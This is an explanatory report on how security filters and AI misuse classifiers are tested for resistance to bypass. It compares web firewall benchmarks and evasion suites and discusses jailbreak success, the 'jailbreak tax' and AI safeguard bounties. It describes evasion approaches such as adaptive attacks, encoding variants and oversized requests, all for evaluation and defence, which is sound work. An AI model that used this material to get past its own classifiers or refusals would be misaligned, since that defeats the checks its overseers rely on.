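# Measuring how well security filters and AI misuse classifiers resist bypass: benchmarks, evasion tests and bounties

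## What counts as bypassing a filter, and what can be measured?

A security filter is a program that inspects requests, files or text before they reach the system it protects, and blocks what it judges harmful. Web application firewalls do this for websites, antivirus products for computers, and misuse classifiers for AI models. All of them sometimes block harmless inputs and miss harmful ones, and people deliberately try to get harmful inputs past them.

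Makers of firewalls and antivirus software advertise how much their products block, and AI companies have begun to rely on classifiers when deciding whether a capable model is safe to release. So it matters how testers measure resistance to deliberate evasion. They have tried vendor benchmarks, laboratory comparisons, suites of disguised attacks, public contests and cash rewards. The results are hard to compare, partly because the tests count different things.

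### What the three filters inspect

A web application firewall (WAF) reads the requests that browsers send to a website. *Web Application Firewall*, an archived wiki page from the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes a set of rules applied to messages sent over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. The rules cover common attacks, such as text that the site's database would run as a command.

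Many firewalls build on a free collection of such rules, the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS). *False Positives and Tuning*, part of the CRS documentation, gives an example of a harmless request that may be blocked. A blogger submits the heading "Welcome To My Blog" with the formatting tags for a heading. At a stricter setting, the firewall may block the post because the tags resemble an attempt to plant a script in the page. The blogging software handles these tags safely, but the firewall checks only the request, not the software that receives it.

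An antivirus product inspects the files and programs on a computer. The standard harmless way to test one is a 68-byte file that contains no virus code but that most products treat as a virus by agreement. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, the publisher's download page for the file, compares testing with real viruses to lighting a fire in the office dustbin to check the smoke detector. Detecting the test file shows only that a product is switched on. Its purpose is to check that security software is installed and active, according to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) from AMTSO, the antivirus industry's standards body for testing.

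An AI misuse classifier is a separate model that screens what a user sends to an AI model, what the model writes back, or both. The AI company Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In an example from its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifier should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. The guarded model has usually also been trained to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model's own refusals.

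### A bypass is not yet a successful attack

A bypass is a harmful input that the filter lets through and that still works against whatever the filter protects. Altering an attack until it no longer works is an easy way to get it past a filter, and a test that counts the result as a bypass makes the filter look worse than it is. For antivirus tests, AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018) asks testers to look out for samples that are corrupted, not viable, or malicious only in certain environments.

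An input "still works" if it would damage a suitable target, whether or not such a target exists. In OWASP CRS's *What we learnt from our bug bounty program*, project co-lead Christian Folini writes that even after a firewall bypass "you still need a weakness in the application to have an exploit". A well-written website may therefore come to no harm even if its firewall is bypassed. A count of firewall bypasses measures weaknesses in one layer of defence, while the number of sites in danger depends on the applications behind the firewall, which the test does not examine.

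An attacker who gets past an AI classifier gains only if the model behind it gives a correct and useful answer. The model may answer badly because the attacker had to distort the request to get it through.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this loss. Judging whether an answer about weapons is any good takes rare expertise, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then applied eight published jailbreaks (inputs designed to get a model past its safety guardrails). They kept two numbers apart: how often the jailbreak drew any answer at all, and how often the answers it drew were right. The jailbreak tax compares the second number with the accuracy of the same model before anyone taught it to refuse:

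jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when unrestricted. With a jailbreak, the restricted model answers 90% of the questions, and 60% of those answers are right. The tax is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%, and the attacker gets right answers to 54% of the questions. Reporting only the 90% would overstate the attack's success. In the actual experiments, the tax was as high as 92% on mathematics, while the best jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy little or not at all.

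Newer models lose less performance when jailbroken than the high figure suggests. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that need a lot of reasoning than on recall of facts. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe, and they expect later models to lose even less. For strong models, then, an attacker who bypasses a classifier is often close to getting a useful answer. Evaluators still have to measure how useful the reply is, because a bypass can also produce an evasive or empty one.

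The grading notes in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) give an answer no credit for ethical alternatives or general, harmless information about the topic. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a scale from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's. Neither method shows whether a beginner could act on the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, cautions about its own results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model's compliance with a harmful request may be a poor measure of risk, since the information could be wrong or too advanced for a novice.

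### Detection rate, false positive rate and balanced accuracy

Most published scores for filters come from three formulas:

- detection rate = harmful inputs blocked ÷ all harmful inputs
- false positive rate = legitimate inputs blocked ÷ all legitimate inputs
- balanced accuracy = (detection rate + share of legitimate inputs allowed through) ÷ 2

The detection rate is also called the true positive rate. In an invented example, four filters each receive the same 1,000 harmful and 10,000 legitimate inputs.

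| Filter | Harmful blocked | Legitimate blocked | Detection rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 200 | 90% | 2% | 94% |
| B | 990 | 1,100 | 99% | 11% | 94% |
| Blocks everything | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Filter A blocks 900 of 1,000 attacks, a detection rate of 90%, and 200 of 10,000 legitimate inputs, a false positive rate of 2%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the 90% of attacks it blocks and the 98% of legitimate inputs it lets through, which is 94%.

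A detection rate means little without the third row, because a filter that blocks everything catches every attack and is useless. The testing laboratory SE Labs makes the same point about antivirus products in *False positives*. In open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026*, a benchmark by a maker of web firewalls, one competitor's product blocked 97.5% of the harmful requests but also 54.4% of the legitimate ones.

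Balanced accuracy shows how poor the two absurd filters are by giving both a score of 50%. Plain accuracy, the share of all inputs that a filter handles correctly, would give the filter that blocks nothing 91%, because it is right about 10,000 of the 11,000 inputs. For this reason, the *balanced_accuracy_score* page in the manual of scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, recommends balanced accuracy for data in which one class is much larger than the other.

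Balanced accuracy, however, gives the two error rates equal weight, regardless of how much of the traffic is malicious or how much harm each kind of error does. Filters A and B have the same balanced accuracy, but most website owners would prefer one to the other. Suppose a site receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Filter B stops 99 attacks and A stops 90, but B also blocks about 110,000 legitimate requests a day, compared with about 20,000 for A. A bank and a recipe blog would weigh these errors differently, so a test should report both rates.

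The two rates also rise and fall together within a single product. OWASP CRS's *What are the Paranoia Levels* explains that an administrator can switch on more rules, which increases both security and false alarms. A firewall's detection rate therefore depends on its setting, and a tester who reports a rate has to say which setting produced it.

All of this assumes that the tester sorted the inputs correctly. If 50 of the 100 harmful inputs that filter A missed were really broken files, its true detection rate was 900 ÷ 950, close to 95%. People can also disagree about what counts as a false positive. *More than FPs* (2013), a post on how Dennis Technology Labs ran its tests, gives the clear case of a product that labels the genuine Windows Notepad a Trojan. It argues that testers should also mark a product down when it merely bothers someone who is running legitimate software.

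### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

In a static test, the tester chooses a fixed list of harmful inputs before seeing the filter, then runs them all through it. Anyone with the list can repeat the test, and every product gets the same inputs. The result is the share of that list the filter blocks.

An adaptive attacker doesn't care what share of attacks a filter blocks. They send an attack, see whether the filter blocks it, change it and try again. One success may be enough because it can often be reused. If a filter blocks 99% of a list of 1,000 attacks, ten get through. Those ten could all stem from one small oversight that the maker can quickly fix, or they could be examples from a large family of attacks that the filter can't recognise. The static score is 99% in either case, but the effort an adaptive attacker needs to bypass the filter is very different.

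The outcome of testing with adaptive attackers depends heavily on who they are, how long they try and what they can see. The Core Rule Set is public, so a tester can read the rules and look for gaps, but a commercial firewall or an AI classifier usually reveals only whether it blocked the last attempt. To test its classifiers, Anthropic ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts against a guarded and an unguarded model, and also invited people to attack a guarded model with whatever techniques they liked. The first test gives a percentage, but the second only shows what those people managed, and a different group might have managed more.

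### What a test can report

Four quantities turn up in the published results.

- The share blocked, which is the detection rate. Reports on AI models often give its mirror image, the share of attacks that succeed.
- The number of distinct bypasses. This depends on the unit. When outsiders attacked the Core Rule Set for rewards in 2022, they filed 175 reports, from which the project extracted 511 separate attack inputs. The developers at first assumed that the inputs within one report were close relatives and that one fix would deal with them all, and OWASP CRS describes their dismay on finding that it often had not.
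- The effort to the first bypass, in hours, attempts or money. AISI needed 10 minutes of expert time to get past the safeguards of one AI system and more than 7 hours for another that came out six months later. Hours of whose time is the obvious question, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Clymer and colleagues would replace the single figure with a curve that plots time spent against the number of harmful requests fulfilled, since a first bypass may unlock one forbidden question or, if it is a universal jailbreak, nearly all of them. They would also let testers keep their accounts after a violation and add the time that a real ban would have cost.
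- The time until the defender fixes a bypass. This measures an organisation as much as a filter. The Core Rule Set's volunteers needed until February 2023 to work through the findings from spring 2022, and many Linux distributions were slow to pass the corrected versions on to users. The imaginary AI developer in Clymer and colleagues' proposal retrains its classifiers every 24 hours.

A test's design determines which of these it can measure. A benchmark runs fixed lists of harmful and legitimate inputs through one or more filters and reports the share of each that is blocked. It is the only common design that routinely produces a false positive rate, because people looking for bypasses have no reason to send legitimate inputs.

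An evasion suite systematically alters attacks that the filter should detect, to test whether it still detects them. The list of attacks is still fixed, but the alterations imitate part of what an adaptive attacker does. In antivirus testing, AMTSO forbids creating new malware for tests but accepts that there can be good reasons to modify existing samples.

Contests and bounties invite people to attack a filter. A contest runs for a limited time, often with prizes for whoever gets through first. It can measure the effort a bypass takes by recording how long the filter held and how many of those who tried succeeded. Anthropic's week-long public challenge in February 2025 was a contest of this kind. A bounty pays outsiders for each qualifying bypass they report. It produces a count of bypasses and, if the organiser publishes the dates, the time to a fix. It can also produce a null result if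 nobody submits a qualifying report.

Software companies have long paid bounties for ordinary security flaws. In a joint post, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI backed similar public programmes for AI safeguards, but warned that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*). In practice, some bounties resemble contests because they run for a limited time rather than staying open indefinitely. The Core Rule Set's lasted three weeks, and Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers lasted two months. Developers can also combine designs, and AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that third parties, such as bounty platforms, gather some of the evidence or check the developer's own.

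## Why do benchmarks rank the same web firewalls so differently?

Two series of benchmarks give conflicting ratings to commercial web firewalls. The security company Check Point runs one through open-appsec, its open-source firewall project. SecureIQLab, a testing laboratory in Texas, runs the other. A firewall from Imperva blocked only about one in eight attacks in Check Point's benchmark, but it came first in SecureIQLab's in 2024, with a security score of 98.8%, and again in 2026, with 100%.

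### Check Point's benchmark

The WAF Comparison Project is a static test. In December 2025, open-appsec sent ten firewalls 74,284 malicious payloads (the parts of requests that carry the attack) and 1,040,242 legitimate requests. It tested three of the firewalls in two configurations.

Nearly all the payloads came from a public collection by the German company mgm security partners, which had gathered them from other public lists. They include SQL injection (commands aimed at a site's database), cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page that other people open) and path traversal (asking the server for files outside the website's own folders). This round added a few hundred attacks inside oversized requests. The testers recorded the legitimate requests while signing up, searching, filling carts and uploading files on 692 real websites, 404 of them shops.

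A program checks that each firewall is reachable and set to block, then sends it every request and stores the responses. Anyone can repeat the test, because the program and the lists are in open-appsec's public *Web Application Firewall (WAF) Comparison Project* repository.

The testers used each product's default settings and tried a second profile on some products. They had to use some judgment about what counted as default, and turned on both of Cloudflare's rule sets and all of Google's rules at the second sensitivity level. Barracuda's default settings blocked nearly all traffic because the firewall miscounted the headers in each request, so the testers turned off its limit on the number of headers.

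| Product and setting | Detection rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-appsec, critical | 99.5% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| open-appsec, default | 99.6% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, default | 91.0% | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| F5 BIG-IP | 79.0% | 2.9% | 88.1% |
| Amazon AWS with F5 rules | 80.4% | 6.1% | 87.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 79.9% | 6.0% | 86.9% |
| ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set | 92.3% | 18.6% | 86.8% |
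| F5 NGINX App Protect, strict | 97.9% | 25.4% | 86.3% |
| Cloudflare | 63.5% | 0.06% | 81.7% |
| Fortinet | 70.1% | 21.4% | 74.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 97.5% | 54.4% | 71.6% |
| Google Cloud Armor | 91.0% | 57.0% | 67.0% |
| Barracuda | 34.3% | 18.2% | 58.1% |
| Imperva (autumn 2024) | 12.0% | 0.009% | 56.0% |

Check Point's product came first in the company's own benchmark for the third year in a row. Check Point also chose the attacks, the settings and the ranking measure. The payload list had grown by only 360 since the previous round, so any vendor, including Check Point, could have tuned its product on it beforehand. The open data partly offsets these problems, because rivals can rerun the test and dispute individual payloads.

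Scores also change between rounds of the same benchmark. open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2024-2025* reports the previous round, in which Cloudflare detected 69.3% of the payloads and F5's NGINX App Protect detected 77.9% at its default setting. A year later, Cloudflare detected 63.5% and NGINX App Protect detected 91.0%. The 360 new payloads make up 0.5% of the list, too few to change a score by 6 or 13 points. If the rest of the list stayed the same, the products or their default settings must have changed.

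### SecureIQLab's benchmark

SecureIQLab tests cloud firewalls that also protect APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. For its *Cloud WAAP v3.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* (2024), the laboratory ran more than 3,500 attacks and more than 6,500 legitimate test cases against 12 products. Under the draft plan for that test, *Cloud Web Application Firewall (WAF) and Application Programming Interface CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2023), the laboratory first tries each attack on an unprotected target to confirm that it works. Check Point's published method lacks this step. The laboratory then places the firewall in front of web applications with known weaknesses, so an attack that gets through is much more likely to be a real bypass.

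The headline security score averages several categories, which cover automated visitors (bots), attempts to overload the site, disguised attacks and the security of the firewall itself. Some of these have little to do with recognising malicious text. False positives get a separate score, but in Check Point's ranking they account for half of the balanced accuracy.

The mix of attack categories has changed from year to year. In its announcement of the next test, SecureIQLab (2025) reported 1,360 attack techniques and an average security score of 74.5% across the 11 tested vendors, down from 85.5%. The average on common web attacks had risen slightly, to 89.5%, but the average on API attacks, which the 2024 security score had left out, was only 55%. Adding API attacks probably explains much of the fall in the security score.

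For 2026 the laboratory added attacks on AI applications and, according to SecureIQLab's *WAAP CyberRisk Validation*, bots that change their attack during a session. Softprom's *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP Report* (2026), a news item from a distributor of four of the tested products, reports that the test used 1,608 attack scenarios and 1,487 legitimate ones. Imperva scored 100%, Akamai 90.9%, AWS 76.3% and Cloudflare 60.9%.

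### Who pays, and whose results appear

SecureIQLab funds its public tests itself, according to its test plans. After testing, it offers vendors an optional partnership that includes marketing rights to the results. Under the terms of its reports, vendors need written consent to use them in marketing, so a good score gives a vendor a reason to buy the partnership. The laboratory also sells custom tests, and its *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* lists them under the heading "Elevate Your Brand". Vendors with poor scores have little reason to pay for any of this. SecureIQLab therefore has a commercial interest in satisfying vendors, though that isn't evidence that it skewed any score.

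SecureIQLab tried to test 15 products in 2024 and published scores for 12. Its results table shows "Contact SecureIQLab" instead of scores for Akamai, Fastly and Radware. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application Firewall V4.0 Test Q1 2025* (2025), the standards body's entry for the following test, lists the products of F5, Fastly, Google and Radware as "Not disclosed". F5 had scored 98.5% the year before. The test plans let vendors opt out even after testing, on limited grounds that SecureIQLab judges. If vendors are more likely to drop out after a bad result, the published averages are too high.

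Under AMTSO's testing standard, a vendor can register as a "participant" and gain certain guaranteed rights, or the laboratory can include its product without that registration. Imperva was the only participant in 2025 and again in 2026, when the other 11 vendors, Check Point among them, were listed as "included", according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026). Under the draft plan for the 2025 test, SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Methodology V3.9* (2024), participants can see the test logs, review their product's configuration before the test, and comment on their scorecard and report before publication. The other vendors may also have been in touch with the laboratory, but only Imperva had guaranteed rights. AMTSO confirmed that both tests complied with its standard, but the standard covers how a laboratory conducts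 a test, so compliance doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

Akamai commissioned SecureIQLab's *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report* (2025), a custom report that compares it with AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare. Akamai, Fortinet and Imperva were the three vendors that reached the top category, "Leader", in the public test that spring, according to Security Boulevard's *Best WAAP Solutions for Enterprise Application Security* (2026). The custom report leaves out Fortinet and Imperva.

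Advertising for the SecureIQLab report puts Akamai 21% ahead of Azure, 40% ahead of Cloudflare and 109% ahead of AWS. If these percentages compare security scores, AWS scored at most 48%, because Akamai could score no more than 100%. SecureIQLab gave AWS 83.1% in 2024 and 76.3% in 2026. Such large swings suggest that a product's score depends heavily on what each round of testing includes.

### Imperva at 12% and at 100%

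Seven vendors have scores in both the WAF Comparison Project and SecureIQLab's 2024 test. This count excludes F5 because the two tests covered different F5 products.

| Vendor | Balanced accuracy, open-appsec | Security score, SecureIQLab 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 87.2% (1st) | 83.1% (4th) |
| Cloudflare | 81.7% (2nd) | 81.8% (5th) |
| Fortinet | 74.4% (3rd) | 96.4% (2nd) |
| Azure | 71.6% (4th) | 87.7% (3rd) |
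| Google | 67.0% (5th) | 80.3% (6th) |
| Barracuda | 58.1% (6th) | 79.8% (7th) |
| Imperva | 56.0% (7th) | 98.8% (1st) |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these seven vendors it is −0.04. Without Imperva it rises to 0.54, which is moderate agreement, so most of the disagreement about the order comes from that one vendor, though six products are too few to establish much.

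Imperva scored low when open-appsec tested its cloud firewall in the default configuration in October and November 2024. The firewall blocked 11.97% of 73,924 payloads.

The difference in scoring can't explain this. In SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024), Imperva's firewall blocked 100% of the SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal attacks. All three types are also on open-appsec's list. SecureIQLab's versions may have been easy, since the 12 products on average blocked more than 98% of each type. But Imperva also blocked 92.5% of the laboratory's 103 disguised attacks, on which the products ranged from 54.9% to 99.3%.

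The legitimate traffic can't explain the difference in detection rates either, because a detection rate counts only malicious inputs. The two testers also agree that Imperva's firewall rarely blocks legitimate requests. It wrongly blocked 0.009% of them in one test and 0.03% in the other.

Imperva's product is unlikely to have been worse in the autumn of 2024, when open-appsec tested it. SecureIQLab ran one round before that test and another after it, and Imperva reached the top category in both.

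This leaves the payloads and the configuration. Imperva has criticised both in Imperva's *Evaluating the Security Efficacy of Web Application Firewalls (WAFs)*. It doesn't name its target, but the "recent WAF comparison project" that it describes, an open-source initiative with a vendor behind it, fits Check Point's. The company makes three complaints about it:

- The test concentrated on cross-site scripting and path traversal and largely overlooked more dangerous attacks.
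- Many payloads used unusual encodings that most web servers would reject.
- In some cases the firewalls ran in alert mode, in which they report attacks without blocking them.

The first complaint doesn't help Imperva much. Its firewall blocked every cross-site scripting and path traversal attack at SecureIQLab, so a test full of those attacks should have suited it.

The complaint about encodings is more serious. If the web server would reject a request, letting it past the firewall isn't a bypass, but open-appsec still counts it as a miss. Its testers put a simple web server behind the firewalls rather than applications that the attacks could damage, so their results can't show which payloads would have worked. But Imperva's firewall let through about 65,000 payloads. Encodings could explain the whole gap only if most of the payloads in the test were harmless, and neither company has shown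 anything like that.

Configuration could explain more of the difference. Open-appsec's program checks that each firewall is set to block before the test starts, which seems to answer the complaint about alert mode. But a firewall can block some kinds of attack and only log others. If the check consists of a few sample attacks, such a firewall would pass it and then let most of the test's attacks through. SecureIQLab also used default settings for most products, but it switched any default setting that only detected attacks to blocking.

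A firewall that mostly logs requests instead of blocking them would have a very low detection rate and almost no false positives, which is what open-appsec measured. Logging is the most likely main cause of the difference, although neither tester has published the settings needed to confirm it. If so, both scores could be accurate, the lower one for customers who keep the default settings and the higher one for those who turn blocking on. Imperva told SecureIQLab that more than 90% of its customers use automatic blocking, so the higher score would be relevant to most of them.

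Open-appsec planned a retest for December 2025 that might have settled the matter. According to open-appsec, Imperva's service stopped inspecting traffic shortly after testing began. It redirected every request, legitimate or malicious, to a nonexistent domain whose name included "checkpoint" and "waftest". The testers concluded that someone had configured this by hand to target their tool. They disqualified Imperva from the round but kept its old score in the results.

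This is one competitor's account of another. The domain name suggests that a person was responsible, but it doesn't show who or why. Imperva's criticism of the project predates the episode, and the company appears not to have replied publicly. Check Point's own edition of the results, *WAF Comparison Project 2026* (2026), omits both Imperva's old score and the redirect.

### Half of all legitimate requests, or almost none

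The two benchmarks differ even more on false positives. All 12 products in SecureIQLab's 2024 test let through at least 99.9% of the legitimate cases, and the worst blocked about seven of some 6,500. In open-appsec's test, Azure's firewall blocked 54.4% of more than a million legitimate requests. Azure's false positive rate was at least 500 times as high in open-appsec's test as in SecureIQLab's.

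Much of the difference probably comes from the test traffic. SecureIQLab simulated people shopping on its test sites, and an ordinary purchase contains little that looks like an attack. Open-appsec replayed real traffic from hundreds of websites, including file uploads, long search queries and large blocks of data. It sent all of this traffic through a single untuned firewall, which no real site would do. One cookie that happens to match a rule could also get every request from a site blocked, so blocking 54.4% of requests doesn't mean that 54.4% of websites would be affected.

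Tuning also affects the rankings. SecureIQLab adjusted each product as needed, following the vendor's public advice, while open-appsec made no adjustments beyond the fix for Barracuda. A shop whose firewall blocked half of its customers' requests would notice within minutes and change the settings. Azure's 54.4% is therefore best read as a measure of how much tuning its default settings need, rather than a forecast of what visitors to a site would experience.

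The two products with the highest rates, Azure's and Google's, both use the OWASP Core Rule Set. But Cloudflare's firewall, which open-appsec describes as built on the same rules, had a rate of 0.06%. How each vendor applies the rules evidently affects the rate a great deal.

SecureIQLab's false-positive test is too easy to show differences between the products. In the 2025 test, the average vendor let through 97.91% of legitimate traffic. Imperva raised the problem in a comment to AMTSO on that test and suggested that the tests should be "more discriminating". The following year, the number of legitimate scenarios fell to 1,487.

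Imperva wrongly blocked none of the 1,487 test cases, and its owner, Thales, now advertises "Zero False Positives" in its *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2026). If a firewall wrongly blocks a share p of requests, the chance that it blocks none of n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. For 1,487 cases, the result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%, or 2,000 wrongly blocked requests per million, assuming the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

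In the statistical appendix to the 2024 report, SecureIQLab also defines a "true positive" as a legitimate request that the firewall allowed. Most testers, including open-appsec, use the term for an attack that the firewall blocked, so SecureIQLab's precision and recall figures can't be compared with theirs.

### What balanced accuracy hides

Open-appsec ranks products by balanced accuracy, and its own figures illustrate the effect of that choice when attacks are rare. Suppose again that a site receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and that the firewalls perform exactly as they did in open-appsec's test. Cloudflare detected 63.462% of attacks there, with a false positive rate of 0.06%. Open-appsec's default setting detected 99.56%, with a false positive rate of 0.994%.

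| | Cloudflare | open-appsec, default |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 81.7% | 99.3% |
| Attacks blocked, of 100 | about 63 | 99 or 100 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, of 999,900 | about 600 | about 9,939 |
| Attacks as a share of everything blocked | 9.6% | 1.0% |

Open-appsec's firewall stops about 36 more attacks. It also blocks about 9,339 more legitimate requests, and an administrator who looks through its log of blocked requests finds one attack in a hundred entries, compared with one in ten for Cloudflare. Dividing the extra legitimate requests by the extra attacks gives the price of each additional attack stopped:

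(9,939 − 600) ÷ (99.56 − 63.46) ≈ 259

On this site, open-appsec's firewall is the better choice if letting one attack through does more harm than wrongly blocking 259 legitimate requests. That is surely true of an attack that would hand over a customer database, but not of an attack on a flaw that the site's owner fixed years ago, which is harmless.

Balanced accuracy also gives missed attacks more weight than wrongly blocked requests. On this site, missing one attack out of 100 lowers the detection rate by one percentage point. A firewall would have to block 9,999 legitimate requests to lower the other half of the score, the share of legitimate requests it lets through, by as much. Ranking the products by balanced accuracy therefore counts one missed attack on this site as heavily as about 10,000 wrongly blocked requests. The benchmark had only 14 legitimate requests for every attack, so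 there one missed attack counted as heavily as 14 wrongly blocked requests. Few website owners would choose either ratio, and a ranking based on how much each kind of error harms them could easily reverse the order of the two products.

### Newly published vulnerabilities

Both benchmarks rely largely on well-known types of attack, and open-appsec says most of the attacks on its list have been public for a long time. The security company Miggo instead tested leading web firewalls against attacks on more than 360 flaws in specific products, taken from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to BetaNews' *Over half of public vulnerabilities bypass web application firewalls*, 52% got past. Miggo also found that leading vendors took 41 days on average to publish a rule for a particular vulnerability, while working attack code appeared within hours.

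Miggo sells a remedy for this. Its chief executive, Daniel Shechter, recommends replacing slow, generic rules with ones generated quickly for each vulnerability, and the company reports that AI-tailored rules can deal with over 91% of the vulnerabilities that got past the firewalls. BetaNews doesn't name the firewalls or give a false positive rate for the tailored rules, so readers can't tell which products did badly or how much legitimate traffic the rules would block.

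Still, the basic finding is plausible. A general rule detects an attack by the features it shares with earlier attacks, and an attack on a newly discovered flaw may have few of those features. Shechter's example is React2Shell, a maximum-severity flaw whose attack code sits in a part of the request that standard rules rarely inspect. A firewall could block 99% of open-appsec's list and still miss many attacks of this kind.

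## What do evasion test suites add to a list of known attacks?

A list of known attacks shows whether a firewall recognises those attacks as written, but an attacker can usually write the same attack in many other ways. An evasion suite therefore changes the form of known attacks without changing their effect. If the firewall blocks the original form but lets a variant through, the alteration caused the bypass.

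The academic tool *WAF-A-MoLE* automated this for SQL injection by altering an attack's syntax while keeping its meaning. It bypassed every machine-learning firewall its developers tested, though they had trained those firewalls themselves.

In a small test, *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) ran its detector on 2,291 malicious database queries, first in their original form and then rewritten in five ways. The detector caught 99.74% of the originals. Two of the rewrites made no difference, two lowered the detection rate to 99.17%, and one lowered it to 96.38%, which raised the number of missed queries from 6 to about 83. The 98.8% average over all five rewrites understates the risk, because an attacker who finds the rewrite that works will keep using it.

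### How GoTestWAF builds and scores its tests

GoTestWAF is a free test suite from the firewall vendor Wallarm. Wallarm explains in *Test your WAF before hackers* that people often measure false positives and neglect missed attacks. Firewall vendors make most tools of this kind. In *Open Source WAF testing tools*, O'Neil (2021) asked a security mailing list for recommendations after finding five tools, all made by firewall vendors.

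According to its documentation, Wallarm's *GoTestWAF* builds each test request from a payload, an encoding (a different way of writing the same characters) and a position, such as the web address, a header or the body. The tool sends every combination, so two payloads, three encodings and one position make six requests. If variants get through in only one position, the firewall probably inspects that position poorly. Users can add their own cases, and outside researchers have contributed some, according to The Daily Swig's *CI/CD support is next for WAF security tool*.

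The suite also sends harmless text to check for false positives. The documentation includes a sample run from February 2024 against an unidentified firewall:

| Type of request | Requests scored | Handled correctly | Weight in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on APIs | 38 | 26.32% | 1/2 |
| Other attacks | 1,774 | 49.61% | 1/4 |
| Harmless text | 216 | 85.65% | 1/4 |

The final score was 46.97%. The 38 API attacks carry half the weight, so blocking one more of them would raise the score about 93 times as much as blocking one more of the other attacks. The score also depends on the choice of variants. The firewall blocked 95.8% of one set of cross-site scripting attacks in the run and 33.2% of the other. The results for each set are much more informative about the firewall than the final score.

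GoTestWAF classifies each attempt by the status code of the response. By default, it counts a request as a bypass if the server answers normally or replies that the page doesn't exist. It doesn't check whether the attack would have worked, so some of the bypasses it reports may be harmless.

### Requests too large to inspect

Inspecting a long request takes memory and time, so many firewalls read only the first part. Open-appsec puts the usual limit at between 8 KB and 128 KB. An attack beyond that point is invisible to the firewall's rules, however good they are. React2Shell drew attention to the problem, and for the December 2025 round of its WAF Comparison Project open-appsec added several hundred attacks inside requests of various sizes. It sorted the ten firewalls by what they did:

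| Behaviour | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Let the request through without inspecting the rest | Cloudflare, F5 NGINX App Protect, F5 BIG-IP, Fortinet, ModSecurity |
| Block the request because of its size | AWS, Azure, Barracuda |
| Inspect the whole request | open-appsec, Google Cloud Armor |

Blocking by size stops the attack but also stops people from uploading large files.

Check Point ran this test, and its own product was one of two in the best category. The other was Cloud Armor, which is surprising because it inspects at most the first 64 KB of a request's body, according to Google Cloud's *Request body content parsing*. The test attacks may have been within that limit, or Cloud Armor may have blocked the requests for some other reason. The second explanation is plausible because Cloud Armor blocked 57% of legitimate requests in the same benchmark. Distinguishing full inspection from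 indiscriminate blocking requires a comparison with equally large harmless requests, but open-appsec's published table gives each product only a label, without blocking rates for large malicious or harmless requests.

The labels may also go out of date quickly. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) began raising its limit from 128 KB to 1 MB because of React2Shell. Its internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the new size, and switching the tool off caused a 25-minute outage for customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Some of the behaviour also depends on settings. AWS lets customers choose, for each rule, whether to inspect only the part within the limit or to treat an oversized request as a match.

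The Daily Swig's *Security research highlights web application firewall security risk* reports that the security firm Kloudle had found such limits at several cloud providers years earlier, and that Google replied that its documentation disclosed its own limit, then 8 KB. The new test set showed the weakness product by product. The overall scores could not have done so, because the new attacks make up only about 0.5% of the payload list.

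### WAFFLED and the importance of checking

Some academic studies generate variants automatically and in far larger numbers. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) left the attack unchanged and altered the parts of the request around it. They were looking for requests that the firewall and the website's software parse differently, so that the firewall misses an attack that reaches the website intact.

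The researchers tested the firewalls of AWS, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, along with the open-source ModSecurity, all at default settings. The firewalls protected small applications built with popular web frameworks, which are ready-made software for building sites. The researchers deliberately used simple attacks and first confirmed that every firewall blocked them in their ordinary form. Their program then sent 373,670 altered requests.

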